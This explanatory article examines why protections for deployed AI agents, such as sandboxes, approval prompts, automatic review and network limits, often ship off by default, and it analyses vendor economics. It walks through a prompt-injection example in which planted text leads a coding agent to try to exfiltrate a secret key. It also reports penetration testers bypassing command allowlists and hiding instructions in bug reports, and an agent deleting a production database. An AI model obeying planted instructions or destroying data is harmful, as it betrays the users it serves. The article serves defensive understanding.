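# Why safety features for deployed AI agents ship switched off, and what changes that

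## What does it mean for an agent's safety feature to be off by default?

An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* by the AI company Anthropic. The best-documented kind are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's own machine. Other agents file expense claims, sort email or click through websites.

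An agent that misreads a request can delete the wrong files, and one under an attacker's influence can send private data to a stranger. Vendors, the companies that make agents, have built protections against both. Whether a protection helps a customer depends largely on its default, the setting it has before anyone changes it. Some protections stay off until the customer turns them on. Others start on, but users turn them off because they interrupt work. Why do vendors leave protections off, and what gets them to change a default?

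"Off by default" describes a single protection better than it describes a whole product, because a product can ship with one protection on and another off. Anthropic ships Claude Code with the sandbox off, but starts interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews risky actions before they run. Other products have the sandbox on by default. Codex starts with a sandbox around its commands and with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Release 1.14 of the code editor Zed turned its sandbox on for every user.

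### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a finished answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run the tests". If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single request, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

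The model produces only text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions, so the vendor can put a check between the text and the actions.

The main security problem arises when the results of an agent's actions return to the model. Files, error messages and web pages enter the same prompt as the user's request, all as text. The harness labels the parts, and the labels carry different priorities, but a model can still mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in a page, file or message for an agent to read and obey. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox finds an email containing instructions to forward the last ten messages to an outside address.

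The main protections act at different points in the loop.

| Protection | Where it acts | What it does when on |
|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | Before the loop starts | Limit which accounts, data and credentials the tools can use at all |
| Prompt-injection screening | As a tool result comes back | Flags text that looks like a planted instruction |
| Approval prompt | Between the model's request and the action | Stops the agent until a person allows or refuses |
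| Automatic review | Between the model's request and the action | Has a second model allow or block the action |
| Sandbox | While a command runs | Limits the files and network addresses the command can reach, through the operating system or a virtual machine |
| Network limits | While a command runs | Block outside connections, or allow only listed addresses; often part of the sandbox, with a separate switch |
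| Logs | After each step | Record requests, decisions and results |
| Spending cap | Across the whole run | Ends the run when it has used a set amount of money |

### One task, with the protections on and off

Suppose a programmer downloads an open-source project and tells a coding agent to "fix the failing test". One file in the project contains a planted instruction for any agent to send the programmer's secret key for a paid service to an outside server. Zed describes an attack of this kind, hidden in a contributor's change to a project's instruction file, and says it has already happened. Planted text can look harmless, so an agent that follows it appears to be doing its job. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report that includes a request to run a short script and post the output. The script sends the latest commit message to a stranger's server.

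In the first round, the model asks to run the tests and gets back the failure message. In the second, it asks to read the file and gets back the contents, including the planted line. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes what happens when screening is on: a separate check looks for attempts to hijack the model and adds a warning to what the model reads. Without screening, the model gets no warning, and the outcome depends on how well the vendor trained it to ignore such attempts.

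Suppose the model follows the planted text and, in the third round, requests a command that would read the key and send it to an unknown server. With approval prompts on, the loop stops and shows the programmer the command. A programmer who reads it will probably refuse, but one who has already allowed forty harmless commands that morning may not read it. If a saved allow-rule covers the command, no prompt appears. With automatic review on, a second model compares the request with what the user asked for, which was to fix a test and did not involve sending a key anywhere. Anthropic strips tool results out of what Claude Code itself sends to this reviewer, so the planted text cannot influence it directly, but the reviewer is still a model and can misjudge the request. With both protections off, the command runs immediately.

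A sandbox, by contrast, restricts a command regardless of the intent behind it. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes sandboxing, which limits the resources a process can reach once it runs, from approval, which determines whether an action may run without confirmation. If the sandbox blocks outside connections, the command starts but its connection fails, so the key isn't sent, even though the model was fooled and nobody refused the command.

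This works only if the network limits are on. Many sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading, so a sandbox with an open network may let the command read the key and send it. Conversely, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* points out that an agent with unrestricted access to files could tamper with the system to regain network access, and concludes that a sandbox needs to limit both.

Account permissions can make the theft impossible by denying the agent access to the key. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes stored secrets available while the environment is being set up and removes them before the agent starts. Logs don't prevent the theft, but they determine whether anyone can reconstruct it later. OpenAI (2026) observes that ordinary security logs show that a process started or a connection was attempted, but not why; an agent's own logs can add the original request and the approval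 decision. A spending cap, which is meant for agents that run all night, would be useless here because one small upload costs almost nothing.

Even with every safety feature on, the protection has gaps. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the product's own command-line tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's sandbox has a similar limitation. An agent inside a sandbox can also edit project files that the programmer later runs outside it.

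Written rules are weaker still. A user can write "never send data to other servers" in an instruction file, and a well-behaved model will mostly comply, but the model receives the rule as text, just as it receives an attacker's instructions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that several rely on this kind of rule, which they call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That seems about right for attacks but slightly harsh for accidents, which instructions do help prevent.

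### Five states of a protection

"On" and "off" don't cover every case, because a product may lack a protection entirely. Wang and colleagues list Aider, a coding agent for the terminal, as having no sandbox. Availability can also depend on the operating system. Kilo, another coding agent, offers a sandbox on macOS and Linux but not on Windows.

An opt-in protection stays off until someone turns it on. GitHub's sandbox for local agent sessions is opt-in unless a company's managed settings require it. An opt-out protection is on until someone turns it off, which can take very little effort. A Codex user can remove both the sandbox and the approval prompts with one command-line option, though OpenAI put the word "dangerously" in the option's name.

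A protection is locked on when the user cannot turn it off. Administrators usually do the locking. OpenAI, for example, requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox on its own staff's machines, whatever the individual engineer prefers. Vendors also lock a few protections themselves. Claude Code has a short list of actions that no mode approves automatically, although a user in bypass mode, the setting without approval prompts, can turn off the confirmation for dangerous deletions.

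In the fifth state, which is the easiest to miss, a protection is on but fails open, so if it cannot run, the product continues without it. For example, when a user has enabled Claude Code's sandbox but a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user has changed a second setting to make it exit instead. A programmer who copies her settings to a new laptop may therefore have the sandbox enabled in her settings file while her commands run without it.

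Developers choose separately whether a safety feature is on by default and what happens when it fails, so counting the features that are on does not show how they fail. Kilo's sandbox is off by default, but once turned on it fails closed, meaning that Kilo does not run a tool if it cannot enforce the sandbox's limits. Automatic review also fails closed in Claude Code and Codex, where an action without a verdict does not run.

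### Default stances

Whole products also have defaults, which Wang and colleagues sort into four stances based on what the system does before a user configures it. A default-open product allows every action unless the user restricts it. A default-partial product allows common actions but not dangerous ones. A default-closed product denies actions until someone configures it to allow them. A tiered product has different defaults at different layers. Their example is OpenClaw, an agent platform that denies actions at the agent level but allows the tools inside its sandbox.

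The labels are useful but less precise than they sound. Wang and colleagues class Codex's normal mode as closed, yet in that mode Codex edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking, and the restrictions apply mainly outside that folder. Their examples of default-open include Cursor's Auto-Run and the "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI, which seem more like modes a user chooses than defaults. Some of the classifications are also out of date. They put Claude Code in the partial group because it asked the user before risky actions, but Anthropic now uses automatic review for most of those decisions.

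A product's default stance describes only its initial permissions. Wang and colleagues found that in most products, permissions widen during use and seldom narrow again, because each "always allow" adds to what the agent may do. By their account, even products that are closed by default become more open as approvals accumulate.

### Who sets the default, and what "secure by default" means

The vendor sets the default and can change it after the customer has bought the product. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes Claude Code as starting with read-only permissions and asking before it modifies anything. A year later, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on several plans, with a notice in the product.

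An administrator acts for the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and can usually override the settings of everyone else in it. In Microsoft's VS Code editor, for example, a policy value overrides the default, the user's choice and the project's settings (*Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*). If no administrator has set a value, the user can choose one for every session in a settings file, or for one session with a command-line option. A person working alone has no administrator, so the vendor's default applies until they change it.

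The project can also carry settings, and in the example of the failing test, an attacker may have written them. Claude Code ignores a project file that would start it in bypass mode. It can also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, until version 2.1.285 a project's settings could turn that retry back on after the user had disabled it in their own settings.

A product is secure by default if its important protections work without the customer configuring or paying for them. It is configurable to be secure if a knowledgeable customer could get the same protections by changing settings. The two look identical on a list of features, but only the first protects a customer who does nothing. Payment is part of the definition because some protections use up what the customer buys. For example, OpenAI notes that automatic review in Codex makes extra model calls, which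 can add to usage.

A customer who changes one safety setting may still be exposed unless they change others too. Microsoft warns that turning on the agent sandbox in its editor does not block outbound connections, which takes a separate setting. A Claude Code user who wants every command to run inside the sandbox must turn it on, prevent Claude Code from starting without it, disable retries outside it, and check that no listed exception lets a command run outside it. Codex blocks network access from the first launch, but a user who turns on access to install one package gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless they also turn on a filter that is off by default.

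## Which protections are on, and which are off, in the agents people use now?

Codex and Claude Code, two of the best-documented agents, have nearly opposite default protections. Codex relies on its sandbox, while Claude Code relies on automatic review. Most other vendors publish less about their defaults, and some of their products appear to start with less protection than either agent.

The table below shows each product's default behavior. The entries for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, and those for Codex come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. Most entries for VS Code, Zed and Kilo also come from the vendors. Three outside studies supply the rest. Wang and colleagues surveyed Google's terminal agent Gemini CLI, the code editor Cursor and Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building company agents, in April 2026. *The 2025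 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's browser Comet and Microsoft's agent builder Copilot Studio as of 31 December 2025. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. A dash means these sources do not give the setting, though the protection may still exist.

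| Product | Approval prompts | Sandbox | Network access | Automatic review | If the sandbox cannot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the user's machine (June 2026) | On for leaving the working folder or using the network | On | Off for commands | Off | Warns at startup; effect on commands unclear |
| Claude Code, on the user's machine (November 2026) | Mostly replaced by automatic review | Off | Open, subject to review | On | Runs commands unsandboxed |
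| Gemini CLI (April 2026) | On | Available; default unclear | – | None found | – |
| Cursor (April 2026) | On for commands, off for file edits | Available; default unclear | – | None found | – |
| VS Code with Copilot (2026) | On, except inside the sandbox | Off | Open, even with the sandbox on, until the user changes a second setting | – | – |
| Zed (release 1.14) | – | On | – | – | – |
| Kilo (2026) | – | Off | – | – | Refuses to run the tool |
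| OpenClaw (early 2026) | – | Off for the main session | Limited only inside the sandbox | None found | – |
| ChatGPT Agent (December 2025) | On for sensitive steps such as checkout | On, in a hosted virtual computer | Limited for terminal commands | – | – |
| Perplexity Comet (December 2025) | Off once a task starts | None found | Open | – | – |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents (April 2026) | – | – | – | Off until the customer attaches a guardrail | – |
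| Copilot Studio (December 2025) | None in runs that an event triggers | – | – | – | – |

### Codex confines commands, Claude Code reviews them

By default, Codex can work freely in the working folder, except that it cannot change the version-control records or its own configuration files there. It asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. If the folder has no version control, which would make a bad edit hard to undo, OpenAI recommends a read-only mode.

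The network limit applies to commands but not to web search, which is a separate tool. By default, search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent encounters fewer prompt injections than it would on live pages, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Choosing full access removes the sandbox and approval prompts and also turns on live search, which increases the agent's exposure to prompt injection.

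Without a sandbox, a command that Claude Code's reviewer approves runs with the user's own access to files and the network. Claude Code also reads files and makes most edits in the working folder without the reviewer checking them. The first time the agent's file tools read something outside that folder, Claude Code asks the user, who can allow all such reads from then on with a single answer.

Anthropic publishes long lists of what the reviewer blocks and allows. By default, the reviewer blocks downloading code and running it straight away, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deploying to production, and overwriting shared project history. It allows read-only web requests, installing packages the project declares, and using a key from the project's settings file with the service the key belongs to. The reviewer also treats limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't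 push", as reasons to block an action. However, it finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so they can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a saved deny rule for any limit that must hold.

In the failing-test example, either default might stop the theft of the key. Codex's protection would depend on how the programmer answers a request for network access, and Claude Code's on the reviewer's judgement.

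Claude Code users can turn on a sandbox, except on native Windows, though Codex has a native Windows sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox confines only shell commands, so Anthropic doesn't consider it sufficient for fully unattended work. For that, it recommends running the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

The two products also seem to differ when a sandbox cannot start, although the evidence is weaker. On Linux, both rely on a separate program called bubblewrap. If it is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, whereas Codex first tries a bundled substitute. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a warning at startup when bubblewrap is missing or the substitute cannot work, but does not specify whether commands then run.

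There is some indirect evidence that Codex doesn't drop its sandbox on its own when a container blocks it. OpenAI tells people in that situation to select full access themselves, which would be unnecessary if Codex dropped the sandbox automatically. This is only an inference, so a company that relies on the sandbox should check it. Part of the check is easy, because OpenAI supplies a command that runs any other command under the Codex sandbox.

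### Where the agent runs, and on which plan

The same product can have different defaults depending on where it runs. Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in an isolated virtual machine, behind a proxy that allows only listed addresses, and keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine. By default, the same task therefore runs with a network limit in the cloud but without one on a laptop. OpenAI's Codex keeps commands offline by default in both places.

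Claude Code's defaults also change when a script starts it in non-interactive mode. The session then uses approval prompts instead of automatic review. No one is there to answer the prompts, so Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval, unless whoever wrote the script has allowed it in advance or supplied another way to approve it.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It kept the feature opt-in for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, so that administrators could look at it first. By November, current versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions with automatic review on every plan.

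The default setting and the cost of automatic review vary by account. Organisations that use Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the US health privacy law, still start with approval prompts, although their staff can switch to automatic review or bypass mode. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the reviewer in August, but in November separate calls to the reviewer still counted toward usage on Enterprise and API accounts. Those accounts avoid the extra calls when Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the main request. In most of Anthropic's other apps, the change to automatic review also began with the Pro, Max and Team plans, in late October.

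As of September 2026, OpenAI suggests that users of its desktop app start most tasks in the mode that asks for approval. Users must enable automatic review or full access in the app's settings before that mode appears in the permissions menu, and they must then select it separately. Claude Code makes it easier to switch to automatic review. When automatic review is available, the approval prompt for a shell command includes an option to approve the command and turn on automatic review.

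### Browser agents and enterprise builders

Outside coding, the fullest record is the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 general-purpose agents from 95 candidates. Each can act with little supervision and either attracts wide public interest or comes from a major developer. Twelve are chat applications with tools (including Claude Code), five are browser or computer-use agents, and 13 are enterprise platforms. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public material, and a second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four entries drew substantive comments.

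Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine of the 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. More than half of the safety fields, 135 of 240, were empty. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of empty fields, at 66%, and chat applications had the lowest, at 44%. Developers of highly autonomous agents did not disclose much more. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, they had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

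The two browser-using agents in the table differ widely in their protections. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent in a hosted virtual computer, limits its terminal's network access, and requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Perplexity's Comet acts on its own once the user starts a task, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented containment for it beyond measures against prompt injection. Security researchers reported several prompt-injection vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025. Vendors cannot turn off network access for browser-using agents, because these agents need to visit unfamiliar pages. Approval at sensitive steps therefore matters more for them than for a coding agent that can work offline.

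Enterprise platforms for building agents leave many of the choices to the customer. Seven of the 13 in the Index describe guardrails, which are optional checks that a customer can add, but no sandboxing. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, according to Wang and colleagues, an agent inherits the permissions of the customer's cloud account, and the customer has to attach a guardrail explicitly. Business users configure agents in HubSpot's Breeze by filling in templates. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. On six platforms, including Copilot Studio, a finished agent can respond to an event such as a new email with no person involved.

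On these platforms, an employee of the customer therefore sets part of the "default", and may have done so months before the agent acts. The people whose records the agent changes may never have seen its settings.

### What two surveys of public documents can show

The survey by Wang and colleagues covers more coding tools than the Index and differs in focusing on how people take part in an agent's security decisions. Besides the 21 production systems, they reviewed 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the papers and systems to agree on categories, then one classified the rest and the other spot-checked the work.

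They found that 16 of the 21 systems let people limit which tools, files or networks the agent can reach, 15 have approval prompts, and 14 accept written rules. None lets users label data as trusted or untrusted. These counts include features that are off by default. Claude Code, for example, is among the 16 even though its sandbox is off until a user turns it on. The Index's figure of nine has a similar limitation, since a vendor can document a sandbox that most customers never turn on.

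Some of the survey's findings are out of date. In April 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that no production system automatically compared an agent's actions with what the user had asked for, and that none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code's default reviewer now does both for many actions, and it blocks those that go beyond the user's request. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

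They also reported that no production system screened actions by risk, although their appendix lists Cursor as estimating risk before it asks the user. By June, Codex had an optional reviewer that assigns each request a risk level and refuses the riskiest. These changes weaken one of their main arguments, that vendors had independently concluded that people must make these decisions. Vendors may have thought so then, but at least one has since changed its mind about who should answer most of the prompts.

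Other entries in the survey conflict with vendors' documents or with other research. The survey treats Codex's sandbox mode as fixed once the user has chosen it, but OpenAI describes a command for switching modes during a session. Its account of OpenClaw refers to tools inside the sandbox, but Eykholt and colleagues found that the main session runs outside the sandbox by default, usually with the user's privileges. An attacker who gained control of that session could in principle change OpenClaw's settings and turn off its other protections.

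Wang and colleagues class both Codex and Gemini CLI as default-closed, but that label may not mean Gemini CLI is sandboxed by default. Codex has the label because it runs in a sandbox with no network access, while Gemini CLI apparently has it because its restricted mode prompts the user before every action. Wang and colleagues record that Gemini CLI can run inside the macOS sandbox or a container, but they do not record that either is on from the start.

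Wang and colleagues also claim that default-open products account for every public incident in their collection. One of these is the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025. Yet they trace that deletion to a sandbox whose settings gave the agent write access to production, so the product had a sandbox, but its settings were too permissive. The Index lists incidents or reported security concerns for eight of its 30 agents, including Claude Code, which Wang and colleagues did not class as default-open. Neither study has data on how many people use each product or how much they use it, so neither can show which defaults lead to more incidents.

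More fundamentally, public documents describe only what a vendor chose to publish. Staufer and colleagues therefore write "None found" when they found no information and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. They tried out some of the products but ran no tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that products may contain undisclosed protections. Documents also can't show how many customers keep a protection on or whether it works.

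### What testers found inside two agent systems

Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, can see some of what documents leave out. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products, an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub and a platform where customers built and published their own chatbot agents. They published the results in May 2026.

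Both products ran the agent's code with excessive privileges, broad access to files and unrestricted outbound connections. Eykholt and colleagues found that the bug-fixing assistant's container could reach storage holding copies of other customers' projects. On the platform, files from one run could remain for a later run, which risked exposing one user's data to another. Both systems used containers, so a buyer who asked only whether the agent ran in one would not have learned of these problems.

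The assistant's protections let it run only listed commands and start work only when a project owner tagged a bug report. The testers got around the list because some of the allowed commands could start others. They also hid instructions in bug reports that looked harmless on screen, so the owner could not see them before applying the tag. The developers had treated the tag as consent to any action the assistant took.

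Two products are too few to show how common such defaults are. The testers also had the assistant's source code, which they say sped up the work but was not essential, and they tested a copy outside production. They reported the flaws to the developers, who may have fixed them since. The study still gives good reason not to assume that an agent in a vendor's cloud is tightly contained.

### Checks on actions are common, limits on reach less so

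Most of the coding agents with a recorded default start with some check on individual actions. Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code ask a person to approve at least some actions. Claude Code usually has a second model review them, and it is the only product in the table that clearly starts with automatic review. Comet and business agents that respond to events are the clearest examples of agents that start without checks on individual actions.

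Sandboxes on the user's own machine are more often off than on by default. Of the six products whose default is clear, Codex and Zed start with one on, while Claude Code, VS Code, Kilo and OpenClaw's main session do not. Agents that run on the vendor's computers more often have some isolation by default, although the penetration tests show that it can be weak.

Network limits are rarer still. Codex is the only agent in the table with a documented network limit on the user's own machine by default. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, commands have no network access until the user or the reviewer approves an address.

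Logs that a security team can use often require setup as well. Codex can send a company structured records of prompts, approval decisions and tool results, but OpenAI leaves that export off by default and hides the text of prompts even when the export is on. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 12 offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit.

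## Why would a vendor leave a protection off?

When a vendor turns a protection on for everyone, its running costs rise immediately and users find the product slower. Most of the benefit goes to customers who keep their files and to strangers whose data the agent doesn't leak. Economists described this mismatch long before AI agents existed. They explained it partly by the fact that buyers usually cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

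### Buyers who cannot judge quality

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses the market for used cars to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. In the example, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer is equally likely to get either kind, so he offers about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

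Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, had reached an even harsher result. In his example, car quality varies evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, owners offer only cars with a quality below p, which have an average quality of p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 3/2 × p/2, or 3p/4, to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys a car.

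A vendor whose agent has a strong default faces a milder version of this problem. If buyers can't distinguish the agent from a weaker one, they won't pay more for it. Akerlof points out that the return on good quality then goes mainly to sellers as a group, because each good product slightly raises buyers' expectations of every seller.

Unlike a used-car buyer, someone buying an agent can often look up a default in the documentation, but finding out how much difference the default makes is much harder. Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, but most of the 30 have no published internal safety results. Buyers can therefore compare some agents on capability, but rarely on safety.

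Experiments support the theory's claims about buyers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, had 330 people make 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. For each one, they could rely on their own judgement or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Without information about quality, participants picked bad systems about as often as they would have by chance, and their estimates of how many were bad barely improved with experience. Showing them each system's accuracy, one of two aspects of its quality, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but helped less when most systems were bad. The experiment had no sellers who could improve their products or leave the market, so it did not test whether hidden quality drives good vendors out.

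A study of smart speakers suggests why some sellers say little about security. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 50 people to choose between discount coupons for a $60 speaker with different security and privacy labels. Their estimates imply that participants would pay about $34 more for a speaker with a strong label than for one with no information, but about $23 more for one with no information than for one with a weak label. Makers therefore gain by advertising strong protections and staying silent about weak ones. Participants said they assumed an unlabeled device was much like others on the market, as buyers do in Akerlof's model.

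In an earlier phase, 130 participants rated multi-factor authentication as safer than a password but would not pay more for it, mainly because it was less convenient. Buyers can therefore recognize that a protection makes them safer and still be unwilling to pay the vendor more for including it.

### Losses that fall on someone else

The company that could prevent a loss may not be the one that suffers it, so better information would not solve the whole problem. Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent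 the money more effectively.

Customers can also pass losses on to others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. *Information Security Economics* describes an early comparison with air pollution, in which the owner of an insecure computer, like someone who burns coal, pays only part of the cost they create.

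If an agent deletes a company's database, the company bears most of the damage. If the agent sends the company's client list to a thief, some of the damage falls on the clients, who did not choose the agent or its settings. In either case, the vendor may lose a subscription, plus whatever the contract and the law make it pay.

### The reward for shipping early

Anderson also explains why a vendor might rationally release a product before it is secure, an attitude he summarises as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, extra copies cost very little, and customers find it expensive to switch. A company that gets ahead can therefore stay ahead.

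A growing platform also needs other companies to build on it. In Anderson's account, Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little security partly because mandatory controls would have made work harder for application developers, whom Microsoft needed to attract. Agent makers have a similar reason to keep outside developers happy. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools. A strict default that broke those tools would make an agent less useful and tool developers less willing to support it.

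Early release can benefit customers. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that can fix bugs after release. Developing a patch costs roughly the same however many customers receive it, so a vendor with a large market has reason to release early and invest in patches. Customers start with a buggier product, but they can use it sooner and receive better support afterwards. In the model, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

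This defence fits software bugs better than defaults. A patch repairs the product for every customer who installs it, but an opt-in sandbox helps only customers who turn it on. To help the rest, the vendor also has to change the default.

Competition doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) studied data from 2007 to 2016 on web browsers, which are free and earn money from advertising. Jo found that vendors patched faster in more concentrated markets, although the effect weakened when one vendor was too dominant. Publicity seems to help more clearly, since earlier research reviewed in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) found that vendors release patches sooner when a flaw becomes public. Both findings concern patching speed, which is only a rough guide to how vendors choose defaults.

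### The vendor's decision as a sum

These arguments fit into a simple formula. A vendor gains by shipping a protection on if

s·D·L + R > F + C

where every amount of money is per customer per year. The numbers below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Fall in the yearly probability of an incident | 0.01 |
| L | Total loss from one incident, whoever bears it | $50,000 |
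| s | Share of that loss the vendor bears | 5% |
| R | Extra revenue from buyers who value the protection | $0 |
| F + C | Vendor's cost from friction, plus the cost of building and running the protection | $60 |

The protection prevents an average of $500 in losses per customer each year (0.01 × $50,000) and costs $60, so society gains $440. But the vendor bears only 5% of the losses. It would spend $60 to save itself $25, so it leaves the protection off. If R stays at zero, the vendor breaks even only when it bears 12% of the losses ($60 of $500).

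The formula also helps separate the information problem from the externality. Suppose the customer bears 75% of the loss and outsiders bear 20%. A customer who understood the protection would pay up to $375 a year for it, and the vendor needs only slightly more than $35 to come out ahead, so better information could change the default. Now suppose the customer bears 5% and outsiders bear 90%. Even a perfectly informed customer would pay no more than $25. Adding the vendor's own $25 brings the total to $50, still less than the cost. Someone would then have to shift more of the loss onto the vendor or the customer, or require the protection.

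An opt-in protection is often a good compromise for the vendor. Customers who know enough to value a sandbox usually know enough to turn one on, so the vendor can win their business by offering it as an option. Customers who would find it annoying never encounter it. But this arrangement fails customers who would benefit from the protection and don't know that it exists or that it is off.

A vendor that already offers a protection as an option has paid to develop it. Turning it on for everyone adds only running costs, support and friction, so C is lower for changing a default than for adding a new feature.

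The benefit to society is $440 only if friction costs users nothing beyond what it costs the vendor. If an hour of a user's time is worth $50, losing about nine hours a year, or roughly two minutes per working day, would cancel the whole benefit. A protection that often interrupts people can therefore be a bad default even if its estimated benefit exceeds its estimated cost.

### What the terms look like for agents

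Public evidence covers parts of this sum, but not the yearly incident rates that a full calculation would need.

D, the reduction in risk, depends heavily on the model behind the agent. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. Without automatic review, attacks against Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, so review could reduce that rate only slightly. With review on, none succeeded against three recent Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review.

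Those figures favour Anthropic's models and should be read with some caution. Anthropic paid for the test, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks were at least new to all the models tested, since Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older Claude model.

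Prompt injection is only one source of harm. Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to look for serious damage the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database. It found such damage in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This suggests that automatic review reduces harm compared with approval prompts. But flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference cannot be converted into a yearly probability of harm for an ordinary customer.

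C includes a charge for every check. Claude Code's reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure usage, each time it checks a tool call. A week before changing the default in August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for these tokens and took on the cost itself. Otherwise, subscribers' usage would have risen without their asking.

Monitoring can also slow an agent down and make the system more complicated to run. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) describes a coordination problem among AI companies that use agents internally. Each might want strong controls, but a company that pays for them alone has less money than its competitors to spend on improving its models. The same pressure probably applies to the products they sell.

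For sandboxes, much of C comes from supporting different operating systems. The Claude Code and Kilo sandboxes, for example, don't cover native Windows. A vendor that turns a sandbox on for everyone has to support every system its customers use, or decide what happens on the ones it can't support. The basic technology is within reach, though. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) describes a coding agent that came with a sandbox, a scanner for add-on instructions and limits on its tools, all installed with one command. It did as well on the paper's 23 tests as the best commercial agent with protections added. Those tests checked only whether each protection worked at a basic level, which is much easier than keeping it working on thousands of customers' machines.

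These costs may help explain why agents that run in a vendor's cloud more often have some isolation by default. The vendor chooses the operating system there, which lowers C. It also bears more of the loss if an agent escapes, because it owns the machines, which may hold other customers' data.

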